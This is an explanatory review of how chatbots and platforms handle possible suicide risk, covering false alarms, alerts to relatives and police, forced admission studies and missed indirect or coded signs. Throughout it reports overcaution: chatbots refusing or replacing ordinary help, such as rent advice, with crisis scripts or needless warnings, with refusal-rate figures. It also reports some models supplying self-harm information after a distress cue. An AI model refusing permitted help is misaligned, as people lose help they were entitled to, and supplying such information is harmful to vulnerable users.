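The researchers drew the examples from news stories and Reddit discussions, which mostly described bad experiences, so the near-neutral ratings are milder than we might expect. But the sample was small and opinions varied widely. The examples also included requests that a model has good reason to decline, such as one for help finding illegal drugs, so the averages don't measure how people feel about false alarms in particular. The interviews are more useful for that, because people described what they had wanted and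 what they got instead.

### The question goes unanswered

This harm is the easiest to establish, because anyone can compare the reply with the question. One user in the interviews had been chatting about getting older and mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. Although he hadn't asked for medical advice, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give any and that he should speak to a doctor.

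After a false alarm, the person behind on rent still doesn't know what to say to the landlord, and may put off the conversation until the landlord has lost patience. Some people would ask again or try elsewhere, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did by switching from ChatGPT to Gemini. The loss is greater for someone who found it hard to post at all and doesn't try again.

A crisis script also leaves out concrete advice, the kind of help people seem to value most from a model. In the Norwegian test described earlier, pupils praised such advice far more often in ChatGPT's answers than in the professionals'. Good advice might also relieve some of the distress, since the rent is a large part of the cause, but neither study measured whether it does.

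### Feeling dismissed or labelled

A person who asks about rent and receives a crisis number may conclude that nobody read the post. The user whose remark about drinking led to a referral said he felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. Another user felt shame when a chatbot told her it couldn't discuss a subject. She manages a disability, and generic suggestions such as taking a walk outside distressed her because they took no account of her life.

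The professionals expected some people to react like this. One told Tang and colleagues that someone who gets only a phone number might feel that the AI is "hanging up on them". Another thought that someone who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help. The first professional suggested naming two crisis services and asking which one the person would be more likely to use, so that they have a choice to make. This would improve a referral for someone who needs one, but it still wouldn't answer the question from the person with the rent problem.

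These accounts are good evidence that some people feel dismissed, but they can't show how many. The six users volunteered to talk about refusals, and people with strong memories of a refusal were probably more likely to volunteer. The professionals were mostly interpreting written accounts of other people's experiences.

There is less evidence about labelling, where a reply suggests that the person has a mental health problem they never mentioned. When Anthropic reviewed how its model Claude Opus 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, it found that the model made fewer assumptions about users' emotional states than the previous version, but was more likely to speculate about diagnoses that might explain their behaviour. The company then changed the model's instructions in Anthropic's own app to stress that it cannot diagnose anyone. The review didn't cover posts about rent or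 report how users felt.

### Trust and later disclosure

One interviewee asked a chatbot for help during an online argument and felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused, despite knowing it was only a machine following safety rules. The user who received the medical referral began wondering what the company would do with his information, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side.

Trust can also recover. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, and said it was like losing a friend. He later thought ChatGPT had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which he thought made the advice easier to accept. His case also differs from the landlord example because he came to believe he had needed the help.

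If a false alarm lowers people's trust, they may disclose less, which could lead to a missed case later. Suppose the person behind on rent gets a crisis script and thinks the word "drowning" triggered it. Next time they might write only "How do I ask my landlord for more time?", even if by then they have started to wish they wouldn't wake up.

The evidence for this is indirect. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, clients often get upset and feel that she has broken their trust. Some seem to decide to tell her nothing more, because they don't want her to call the police again. But she was describing clients at real risk, and calling the police is much more drastic than giving someone a phone number. She also has later sessions to repair the relationship, and she doubted that an AI could repair it as well as she could.

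Some of the Reddit users mentioned earlier also held back in therapy because they feared the therapist would report them. None of these researchers followed people after a false alarm to see whether they disclosed less. A trial could test this by randomly giving people with practical questions either a crisis script or advice, then comparing how much they disclosed in a later conversation.

### Warnings that people learn to skip

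Adding a hotline number to good advice once does little harm. But if someone posts about debt twice a week for a year and a model wrongly adds a crisis message to one in ten posts, they will see about ten of these messages. If the model adds the number whenever a post sounds unhappy, they could see it 104 times, once for every post. When it appears every time, the writer also can't tell from it whether the model detected anything unusual in a given post.

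One person Tang and colleagues interviewed had learned to spot the "boilerplate language" in her chatbot's otherwise normal replies. She came to prefer outright refusals, because at least she could tell what was happening. Another interviewee compared referrals to the advice on a box of painkillers to see a doctor if a headache lasts more than three days, which he thought almost nobody follows.

None of the respondents in the crisis survey described earlier contacted a helpline, even after repeated recommendations, which also fits this account. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user complains that hotline messages appear when the user is describing their own life and not asking for help. The user says the messages make them more distressed and angry, and asks for a way to turn the messages off. This is a single complaint,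 so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

None of this measures whether people heed a warning less each time they see it. They might ignore a hotline number from the start. Repetition could even help a little, if someone who has skipped the number many times remembers it when they need it. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often people see a referral and record what they do when they are later at risk.

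### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that might result when a chatbot's safety rules abruptly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially without any transition. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safety measure, not from the person's original problem.

In their account, a person comes to trust a chatbot that responds warmly, then discloses something painful, which triggers a safety rule. The chatbot switches to a scripted message or ends the conversation, often when the person most needs support. The person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to look for help from a chatbot or from people.

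Ni and Yang base this account on research about human relationships. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without preparing the client, because doing so can cause distress and mistrust. The researchers accept that a conversation with a chatbot isn't therapy, since nobody has agreed on goals or taken professional responsibility. They argue that people can still come to feel safe with a chatbot and depend on it, so ending the conversation suddenly could hurt them in a similar way.

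Ni and Yang propose this harm as a concept and have not measured it. Their main illustration is one anonymised post from the social media platform RedNote, whose writer felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted the conversation. They say they are offering a framework rather than causal claims, and they call for studies of how often the harm occurs and how severe it is.

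Such studies would have to account for the distress that people often feel before they trigger a safety rule, since feeling worse afterwards doesn't prove that the refusal was to blame. A fair test would compare people in similar distress who received either an abrupt refusal or a gentler one. The paper discloses that Ni also founded an organisation that explores the use of AI in mental health.

Ni and Yang suggest replacing sudden refusals with a gradual process. The chatbot would explain its limits early. If a risky subject came up, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain words that a safety rule applies, and offer two to four options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would also make clear that the limit was its own and not the person's fault. The researchers want trials of whether this keeps people in dangerous conversations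 for longer.

The concept applies better to a long private conversation than to a first reply under a public post, where there is no warm exchange to interrupt. The proposed remedy would also be excessive for the landlord question, which doesn't call for a refusal, even a gentler one.

### Crisis messages during therapy exercises

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cautious replies get in the way of treatment. It starts with prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress in which a patient describes a frightening memory in detail and stays with the distress it causes. The patient is supposed to learn that they can bear the memory, and interrupting to comfort them can prevent that.

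The researchers had four models reply as the therapist at 250 moments in synthetic therapy conversations. Three other models judged the replies, and no patients took part. In one example, a patient was reliving a car crash. The reference reply only asked how distressed the patient was. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient they were safe, guided them through a breath and mentioned emergency services and a crisis line.

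The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought crisis resources into an exercise where they didn't belong:

- 139 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite;
- 83 for Qwen 3.5 122B;
- 50 for GPT-OSS-20B;
- 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These seem to be counts of individual verdicts, so one reply could count up to three times. Even so, three of the models often treated a painful memory as a present emergency, while Sonnet almost never did.

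The second part of the study is closer to the landlord example. The same models worked through 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, many of them about everyday matters such as work and housework. In each exercise, a model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and suggest a more balanced one. The judges found unnecessary safety messages in at most 0.7% of any model's replies. Gemini, which had the most flags in the exposure scenarios, had none.

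That result is encouraging, but the models had instructions to leave out crisis resources unless the client expressed imminent danger. Models can therefore help with ordinary problems without raising a false alarm when a developer instructs them this way. The result doesn't show how they would reply to a stranger's post without that instruction.

Suhas BN and colleagues then added a mention of self-harm to 29 exercises about low-risk subjects. The judges found a safety message in 31.0% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%. Sonnet usually completed the exercise and then added a check-in about the client's safety. The researchers count the check-in as interference and argue that in a real session it would make the therapist seem more worried about liability than about the task.

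This is weak evidence of a false alarm, because a therapist has good reason to ask about thoughts of self-harm that a client has just mentioned. The exercise was also finished in nearly every case, so the client lost little. GPT-OSS-20B left out part of the task in 29% of these exercises, which would matter more to a person seeking help. But it also left 8% of the ordinary exercises incomplete, so caution may not be the only cause.

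The study doesn't establish the claim in its title. The researchers blame safety training, but they didn't compare the same model before and after that training. Their finding that replies got much worse at the highest level of risk is based on only six scenarios, and Sonnet's score for therapeutic appropriateness on those six appears as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. GPT-5.4 assigned the risk levels, and its rating of imminent risk for a scenario in which a patient remembered a hostage situation may itself have been a false alarm.

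### How often models refuse harmless questions

Some developers publish how often their models refuse harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model refused none of the harmless requests about suicide and self-harm when it ran without the Claude app's usual instructions. In the app, it refused 0.45%, or about one in 220. In an earlier card, from July 2026, Anthropic reported that five other Claude models refused between 0% and 0.23% without the app's instructions. In the app, the four models available refused between 0.39% and 0.45%.

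These rates are very low, but they don't measure the kind of false alarm in the landlord example. Anthropic describes the harmless requests as being on topics like suicide prevention research, and puts ambiguous situations in a separate group. A student asking about prevention programmes mentions suicide without showing distress, so a model could answer every such question and still send a hotline number to everyone who is distressed about money but hasn't mentioned suicide.

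The tests also count only refusals, so a reply that gives good advice but adds an unnecessary hotline number is not counted. A reply that contains only a crisis script may or may not be counted, depending on how the grader treats replies that never openly decline.

OpenAI's published tests don't detect false alarms. Its October 2025 tests of ChatGPT in sensitive conversations mainly checked whether a reply contained anything OpenAI's policies forbid. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on a later model, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's mental health and self-harm measures still count only policy violations. An unnecessary crisis script doesn't violate those policies, so it would pass, as would a helpful answer about rent.

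A developer could measure the problem by collecting posts about rent, exams and break-ups that contain no suicide-risk language, then reporting how many replies include a crisis referral and how many answer the question. The second figure matters because a referral does far more harm when it replaces the advice than when it comes after the advice.

### Is a brief question a false alarm?

Losing a job might be reason enough for a brief risk check, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. If so, the reply with advice alone is incomplete. The best argument for checking is that someone may find it easier to write about rent than about wanting to die, and a reply that discusses only the rent gives them no opening to mention suicide.

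A question about suicidal thoughts doesn't flag anyone as at risk until they answer it, so it isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. In the peer support pilot described earlier, every patient answered a question about whether they had wished to be dead, and it would be odd to call each "no" a false alarm. A crisis script, however, treats the person as though they had already said yes.

Suppose 1,000 people post about losing a job, and they resemble US adults in general, 5.2% of whom reported serious thoughts of suicide in the official figure cited earlier. About 52 would have had such thoughts, though not necessarily that week. If a model gives everyone advice and asks one question about suicidal thoughts, 948 people read a sentence they didn't need. If it sends everyone a crisis script instead, those 948 get no practical advice, and the other 52 still haven't had a chance to say what they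 are thinking.

There is some support for asking. Users in Tang and colleagues' interviews wanted chatbots to check what they meant before refusing, and one said that a gentle question wouldn't make him feel unsafe. But they were talking about questions to clarify their meaning, and a direct question about suicide could feel quite different. Anthropic reports as an improvement that Claude Fable 5.1 more often asks users directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts. However, it saw this in conversations that were already about suicide or self-harm, where the question is much less surprising than after a request for help with a landlord.

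Clinicians also keep such checks short when the answers are reassuring. One told Tang and colleagues that she asks about a plan, then the means to carry it out, then past attempts, and becomes more concerned with each yes. Someone who isn't suicidal would need to answer only the opening question. A "no" gives a model a reason to move on to the advice, though it can't rule out risk. As noted earlier, most patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

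Some clinicians would go further and refer people to human help by default. One said chatbots should defer to professionals because nobody can predict how a person in distress will interpret a chatbot's words. This is a reasonable argument against letting a chatbot counsel someone through a crisis, but a much weaker one against letting it explain how to ask for more time to pay the rent, which it can do with or without a referral.

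Some people will still feel labelled by the brief check, and people could start to skip it if it appears in the reply to every unhappy post. Deciding which posts should prompt it is also hard. When three models rated Suhas BN and colleagues' therapy scenarios, their ratings of whether a crisis response was needed differed in 70.8% of cases.

One question after the advice seems a reasonable compromise for the person behind on rent, particularly in a private chat. That order shows them that the model has dealt with the rent. The question should refer to their own word, "drowning", so they know why the model is asking. If they answer that it's only the money, the model should help them write to the landlord, because sending the crisis script at that point would turn the check into a false alarm.

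## When a flag brings in moderators, relatives or police

A false alarm does more harm once someone else acts on it. A person whose post about being behind on rent is mistaken for a sign of suicide risk can ignore a hotline number, but not a police officer at the door. Other people also learn something private, which may be untrue, and explaining that the post was only about money may no longer be enough to end the matter.

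| What the flag sets off | Who learns about it | What a false alarm can cost |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt with support options | Only the user | Irritation, or a question left unanswered |
| Review by company staff | Strangers at the company | Privacy, and staff time that someone in danger may need |
| A notice to a parent or chosen contact | Someone the user knows | A revealed secret or a damaged relationship |
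| A call to the emergency services | Police, and perhaps a hospital | A frightening visit, or admission against the person's will |

Because most flags for rare events can be wrong, a lot depends on who checks them before the police hear about them.

### How Facebook scored and reviewed posts

Facebook's suicide-prevention system is the main precedent for linking software to the emergency services. According to *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017), the company began with a limited test in the US. Software picked out posts very likely to include suicidal thoughts, and staff reviewed them even if nobody had reported them.

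Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains the scoring. The company's engineers started with a list of words and phrases, but it couldn't separate suicidal posts from complaints about homework. They then trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as labels. The classifier split each text into short chunks of words, raising the score for chunks more common in suicidal posts and lowering it for those more common in other posts.

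At Facebook, one classifier scored the post and another scored the comments under it. A third program combined these scores with details like the time of day and the day of the week, and sent posts with high enough results to staff. The engineers later added neural networks, including one trained on comments from cases that staff had considered for in-person help. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that friends tended to write comments like "Tell me where you are" in the most serious cases and "Call anytime" in less urgent ones.

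Early versions of the classifier raised too many false alarms for reviewers to use. The engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless, since these were the easiest to mistake for suicidal ones.

If a reviewer thought the writer was at risk, Facebook showed the writer helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, staff could contact the local authorities.

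Neither account gives the system's sensitivity, specificity or precision. The engineers say only that it didn't find every suicidal post and that they combined classifiers to maximise recall. The labels came from reviewers, so a published accuracy figure would have measured only agreement with those reviewers. In 2021 Facebook added a note to both accounts saying they might be out of date.

### Why the EU got a more limited version

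In early 2019 Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to monitor posts for suicide risk there and notify police or voluntary organisations about users. The regulator questioned whether Facebook had a legal basis for using health data and other personal data that EU law gives extra protection, and whether its safeguards were adequate. Facebook argued that a public interest exemption applied. The regulator suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities before going ahead.

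Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021), in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, describe Facebook's system as banned in the EU, mainly because users had not given specific consent. The regulator's account suggests unfinished discussions more than a ban. Its commissioner, Helen Dixon, told The Journal (*'Needed further thinking'*, 2021) that the project needed more analysis and that Facebook seemed content to accept this.

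In late 2020 the regulator raised no significant concerns about a narrower use of the software, finding content that broke Facebook's rules. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) explains that in the EU the software could make a post less visible or, if its confidence was very high, remove it, but could not send the post to staff who might offer help. Someone in distress could therefore lose some or all of the audience for their post without anyone at the company contacting them.

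The UK had the same restriction until April 2022, when the company began sending flagged posts to reviewers there after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. At that point the EU was the only exception.

### Samaritans Radar

The UK charity Samaritans tried sending alerts to other users without anyone reviewing them first. On 29 October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter add-on that let people monitor one another's tweets. It searched for words and phrases that might mean someone was struggling, then emailed the subscriber about the tweet, with a link to advice on offering support. Samaritans said the add-on was meant to give people a second chance to see a friend's worrying tweet.

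Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. Radar had monitored people without notifying them or getting their consent. Critics feared that people would censor their own tweets and that bullies would sign up for alerts. In a blog post quoted by Responsible Data, a former Samaritans volunteer asked how it would feel to know that a stalker was getting an alert about every "3am mental health crisis tweet". Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* also lists complaints about Radar's high error rate and its opt-out, which required people to make their tweets private or join a list kept by the charity.

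Radar drew tweets to the attention of anyone who had signed up, including people the writer would never have chosen to tell. The best defence of it is that the tweets were already public, but without an alert, followers could easily have missed a tweet posted at 3am. Better accuracy wouldn't have solved this problem, because a bully can do more harm with a correct alert than with a wrong one.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

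A newer feature, Trusted Contact, avoids several of Radar's faults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details from the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

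OpenAI aims to review each Trusted Contact case in under an hour and acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. An hour is a long time if someone is in immediate danger, so the feature can't replace an emergency call. A false alarm may cause nothing worse than an awkward phone call from the person the user chose as their contact.

Teenagers usually have less choice about who is told. If OpenAI detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, it alerts parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. It also blocks the searches and shows the teenager sources of help. Meta introduced the alerts in some countries first,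 then announced that it would extend them to the EU, Brazil and India. It told teenagers as well as parents that the alerts were coming.

Meta's alerts about chats with Meta AI, described earlier, are newer. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) lists the US, UK, Australia and Canada as the first countries to get them, with the rest of the world to follow by the end of the year.

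A teenager might search for these terms because of a friend or a school assignment. Instagram told RTÉ that it wants to avoid sending unnecessary alerts, because too many would make them less useful overall. The effect of an alert also depends on the parent. A supportive parent might start a helpful conversation even after a false alarm. But a teenager who is distressed because a parent is violent, or who is hiding their sexuality at home, could be worse off even if the alert is correct.

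### When companies call the police

Meta still contacts emergency services about Facebook and Instagram users it thinks are in imminent danger. In July 2026, it was also working on emergency alerts as part of its protections for Meta AI.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes notifying police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Fox News reports, however, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said police might become the fallback when a distressed teenager's parents can't be reached.

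### Welfare checks

In a welfare check, police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. Mason Marks argues in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that calling the police because of Facebook's predictions exposes users to warrantless home searches, violent confrontations and worse mental health. These risks are serious, but we can't say how often they occur without following up with the people police visited.

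Referring someone to a crisis line can also lead to a visit from emergency services. Counsellors at some lines, including 988 in the US, may send them without the caller's agreement if they believe the caller's life is in immediate danger. This could save a caller who can no longer keep themselves safe, but it could also put off someone who wants to talk and fears the police.

Responders may take the person to a hospital, where a doctor decides whether to admit them against their will. According to Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), many US states allow this only if the risk of suicide is imminent. A wish to die, persistent suicidal thoughts or even a plan is not enough unless the clinician believes the person will act very soon. Doctors often disagree about who meets that standard, and researchers have used their disagreement to measure the effects of forced admission.

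### What happens after forced admission

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from June 2014 to the end of 2023. Doctors admitted 78% of these patients, at first for up to five days. Doctors try to admit the people at greatest risk, so simply comparing admitted and released patients would be misleading.

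The researchers instead relied on patients being assigned almost at random, to whichever doctor was free. Doctors' admission rates varied widely, from 64% of patients near the bottom of the range to 93% near the top.

Suppose two such doctors each evaluate 1,000 similar people. The second admits 290 more of them, so if more of the second doctor's patients later die, the extra admissions are the likely cause. The effect on people whom only some doctors would admit is then:

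> effect of admission = difference in outcome rates ÷ difference in admission rates

If the second doctor's patients had three more deaths per 1,000, a difference of 0.3 percentage points, the effect would be 0.3 ÷ 0.29, or about 1 percentage point. The real analysis covered 424 doctors and compared patients who could have seen the same group of doctors.

The researchers estimate that 43% of the patients were "judgment calls", whom some doctors would have admitted and others released. For these patients, admission nearly doubled the risk of both outcomes over the next three months:

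| Outcome within three months | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or accidental drug death | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Admission may do harm by disrupting people's lives. It reduced earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, about 19% of employed patients' average earnings in the quarter before. The loss was concentrated among people held for more than five days. Admission also raised the use of homeless shelters in the first month by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not stayed in one during the previous year.

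The design provides good evidence that admission caused the harm, because patients' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they saw a strict or a lenient doctor. But the findings are preliminary and come from one county with a high admission rate. They don't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, so they don't argue against admitting someone who is clearly about to act. The researchers also counted suicides together with accidental drug deaths, so the findings don't show how much suicides alone rose.

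These patients also differ from people whom a platform flags over a post. About half the cases involved a reported suicide attempt, and many involved danger to others or an inability to look after oneself. Police started 22.5% of the referrals, but the study doesn't identify any that began with an alert from a social media company.

Emanuel and colleagues also looked for harm from the evaluation itself, which usually begins with police taking the person to hospital. County officials approve most requests for an evaluation from relatives and friends, but some officials approve more than others, so the researchers could make a similar comparison. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

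### People reached in time

The best argument for bringing in someone else is that a person may be about to act and unable or unwilling to ask for help. Emanuel and colleagues cite research finding that most people who die by suicide had planned it only briefly, so even a short interruption could matter. Friends may also report a post too late or not at all. Mosseri says that between August and October 2020, software detected more than 80% of the US accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services. Some of those people might otherwise have received no help, although friends might have reported others later.

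Facebook counted more than 100 welfare checks prompted by its software in one month of 2017, and Card reported more than 1,000 by September 2018. New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* gives a later figure of 3,500 cases in which the company called local authorities. Meta says such alerts have saved lives, and it would be surprising if none of the thousands of visits had.

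However, these figures cover only the number of visits, not what responders found. If one visit in ten reached someone in immediate danger, 3,500 visits would mean urgent help for 350 people and an unnecessary visit for 3,150. If only one in 100 did, 35 people would have needed the visit. Both rates are consistent with the published counts, but they lead to very different conclusions about whether the system is worth running.

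Marks concluded that the risks were high and the benefits unclear, and that Facebook should do less of this monitoring. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, calls the argument for regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist". Better data could settle part of this dispute. Marks had already asked Facebook to share its predictions with medical researchers, who could compare them with what responders found and how people were doing months later.

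### Privacy and open talk

A doctor who learns that a patient is suicidal has to follow rules about whom to tell. In the US, Celedonia and colleagues explain, the main health privacy law covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers, but not a social media company that infers someone's health from their posts. Users also seem largely unaware that Facebook looks for signs of suicide risk. The researchers want an ethical review before companies collect such data, and favour giving companies duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality like a doctor's. According to CBS News, the psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett similarly argued for review by outside experts and informed consent.

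Trusted Contact lets users consent in advance by choosing who should be told about a crisis. But it misses everyone who never turns it on, including people who have nobody to nominate. Scanning every post could reach them, but it would also mean monitoring people who never agreed to it.

Monitoring may also discourage the disclosures it depends on. Radar's critics predicted this, and Speaking of Suicide similarly warns therapists that clients need to be able to discuss suicidal thoughts without the therapist rushing to hospitalise them. If enough people stop disclosing suicidal thoughts, a system could lose more chances to help than it gains, even if all its flags are correct. None of this evidence shows how many people would stop.

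Users can also report posts in bad faith. Someone could report a harmless post to taunt its writer with a crisis message. A reviewer who reads the post can stop some of these reports, but a hoax is harder to catch when a harasser uses a stolen account or impersonates the target. The alarming post then looks genuine, and police could visit someone who never wrote it. Contacting the person first would expose some hoaxes but could delay help in a real emergency.

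## Under-detection: indirect, coded and gradual signs of suicide risk

A model under-detects when it answers someone at risk without recognising the risk. This differs from recognising a risk but rating it too low. In the triage test described earlier, 15 chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, but every message they read stated the relevant facts. People at risk often leave those facts out. They may hint, use a code word or reveal a little at a time, and a model that responds well to "I want to kill myself" can miss these signs.

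| Kind of sign | Example | Why a model may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect statement | "They'd all cope fine without me." | It contains no word for death or suicide |
| Ordinary question in a worrying context | "My divorce came through today. How do I add my sister to my bank account?" | Each sentence is harmless by itself |
| Code word or altered spelling | "Thinking about sewerslide again." | A filter may not know the spelling |
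| Figure of speech | "I'm ready to go home." | It usually means just what it says |
| Risk that builds up | Several weeks of posts, each a little more hopeless | No single post is alarming |

One message can belong to several of these kinds, and few researchers test them separately.

### Statements that don't mention suicide

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,308 texts that imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model wrote the texts from patterns that psychologists associate with suicidal thinking, such as treating one failure as total failure, and set them in situations such as unemployment or bereavement. The researchers kept a text only if two readers agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

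GPT-4 then judged the replies. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, go beyond general reassurance and encourage them to seek support. Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies were suitable 86% of the time, GPT-4o mini's 59% and Llama 3.1 70B's 36%. Newer models have long since replaced all eight.

The researchers also gave the models a hint that the user had been expressing concerns about purpose and belonging. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, falling from 7.8% to 2.0% for GPT-4o mini. But suitable replies also became rarer for six of them, falling from 61% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1.

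These scores rate the models' replies, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. A model could have noticed the risk and still lost marks for not mentioning outside support. Every text was also meant to be suicidal, so a model that referred everyone to a professional would probably have done well. Song and colleagues tested detection more directly with the synthetic posts described earlier. GPT-5 missed 48% of indirect statements when told to judge like a balanced expert.

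Clinician-designed conversations are a more realistic test. The Seattle company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians create 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, with both explicit and subtle signs of risk. The six models mpathic tested generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*.

Trained clinicians scored the replies, and GeekWire reports how three of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest overall to how a clinician would respond. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies but was not always proactive enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the signs were obvious but was weaker on subtle early ones.

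This ranking doesn't show how often each model missed a subtle sign. Axios points out that leading AI developers pay mpathic to improve how their models handle such conversations, so the company benefits when a test shows that models need more work. Its finding is still plausible because it matches what researchers without that financial interest have found.

### Ordinary questions in a worrying context

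Someone who has just suffered a loss may ask a factual question that would be unremarkable from anyone else. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) included such a message in a test led from Stanford University. The message mentioned losing a job, then asked for information that a person could use to harm themselves. A reply counted as appropriate only if it withheld the information.

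The full test had ten messages, two for each of five mental health symptoms. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately to the messages about suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time across all ten messages. The researchers had given the models detailed instructions based on clinical guidelines, which improved their scores considerably, so the models would probably do worse without them. The researchers also tested five publicly available therapy chatbots, and two of these supplied the information after the user mentioned the lost job.

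An inappropriate reply doesn't prove that a model missed the risk. In one example, GPT-4o suggested contacting a mental health professional and then answered the question anyway, so it probably recognised the risk but didn't act on it.

Moore and colleagues tested only language models from 2024 or earlier. The newer tests described below use different messages, so they can't show directly how a current model would answer this one.

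*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) covered a wider range of messages. The researchers had GPT-4o mini sort 2,046 user inputs from 12 public datasets into six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviours. It labelled 60% of them as no crisis. Five models then answered every input three times, and GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

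| Model | Harmful replies, all inputs | Harmful replies, self-harm inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The rates for all inputs look low partly because most inputs involved no crisis. For suicidal ideation, the share of harmful responses was 0.35% for GPT-5 nano, 0.96% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.40% for Grok 4 Fast. These were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models from the same companies.

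All five models had trouble with indirect or ambiguous inputs, especially requests for information about self-harm or suicide. They often gave a neutral, factual answer and made little or no attempt to find out whether the person was at risk. Yet models could label such inputs as a crisis when asked to classify the text. This suggests that the models were sometimes able to detect the risk but didn't when they were answering a question. If so, a separate program that only looks for risk could catch some of what the chatbot misses.

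Arnaiz-Rodriguez describes this pattern in the replies but doesn't give a rate for it. Each model in the test saw only the user's words, without the replies or any earlier conversations, so it lacked some of the context that could reveal risk. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored within one point of a human rater 84% of the time, while two human raters scored within one point of each other 95% of the time. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain Grok 4 Fast's high rate, but they could explain the small differences between the other models.

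### Code words and figures of speech

People sometimes use algospeak, respelling or replacing a word because they expect a platform to block it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which covers coded language in general, describes several methods, such as choosing a softer expression, replacing some letters with an emoji, moving the space between words or switching to another language. A word list catches only the versions already added to it.

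*Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports the results of searching four platforms for mental health terms. Common terms brought up help resources on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram, but coded terms got past moderation on all three. Someone who searches for a coded term may therefore miss the help resources that the common term would have brought up. The researchers also warn that when platforms censor common terms, the substitutes can become common themselves, and platforms face the same moderation problem again.

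*Digital mental health and hidden support* analysed TikTok posts about self-injury without suicidal intent and found that none carried a sensitive-content notice from TikTok. The researchers suggest that indirect and coded language may explain this, but they didn't test it by comparing coded posts with plainly worded ones.

Both studies looked at platforms, not language models, which can use the rest of a message to infer an unfamiliar word's meaning. The small drop Wang and colleagues saw when they hid suicide-related words, mentioned earlier, is encouraging. But it doesn't show that models can interpret code words, which can mislead them in a way that a missing word cannot.

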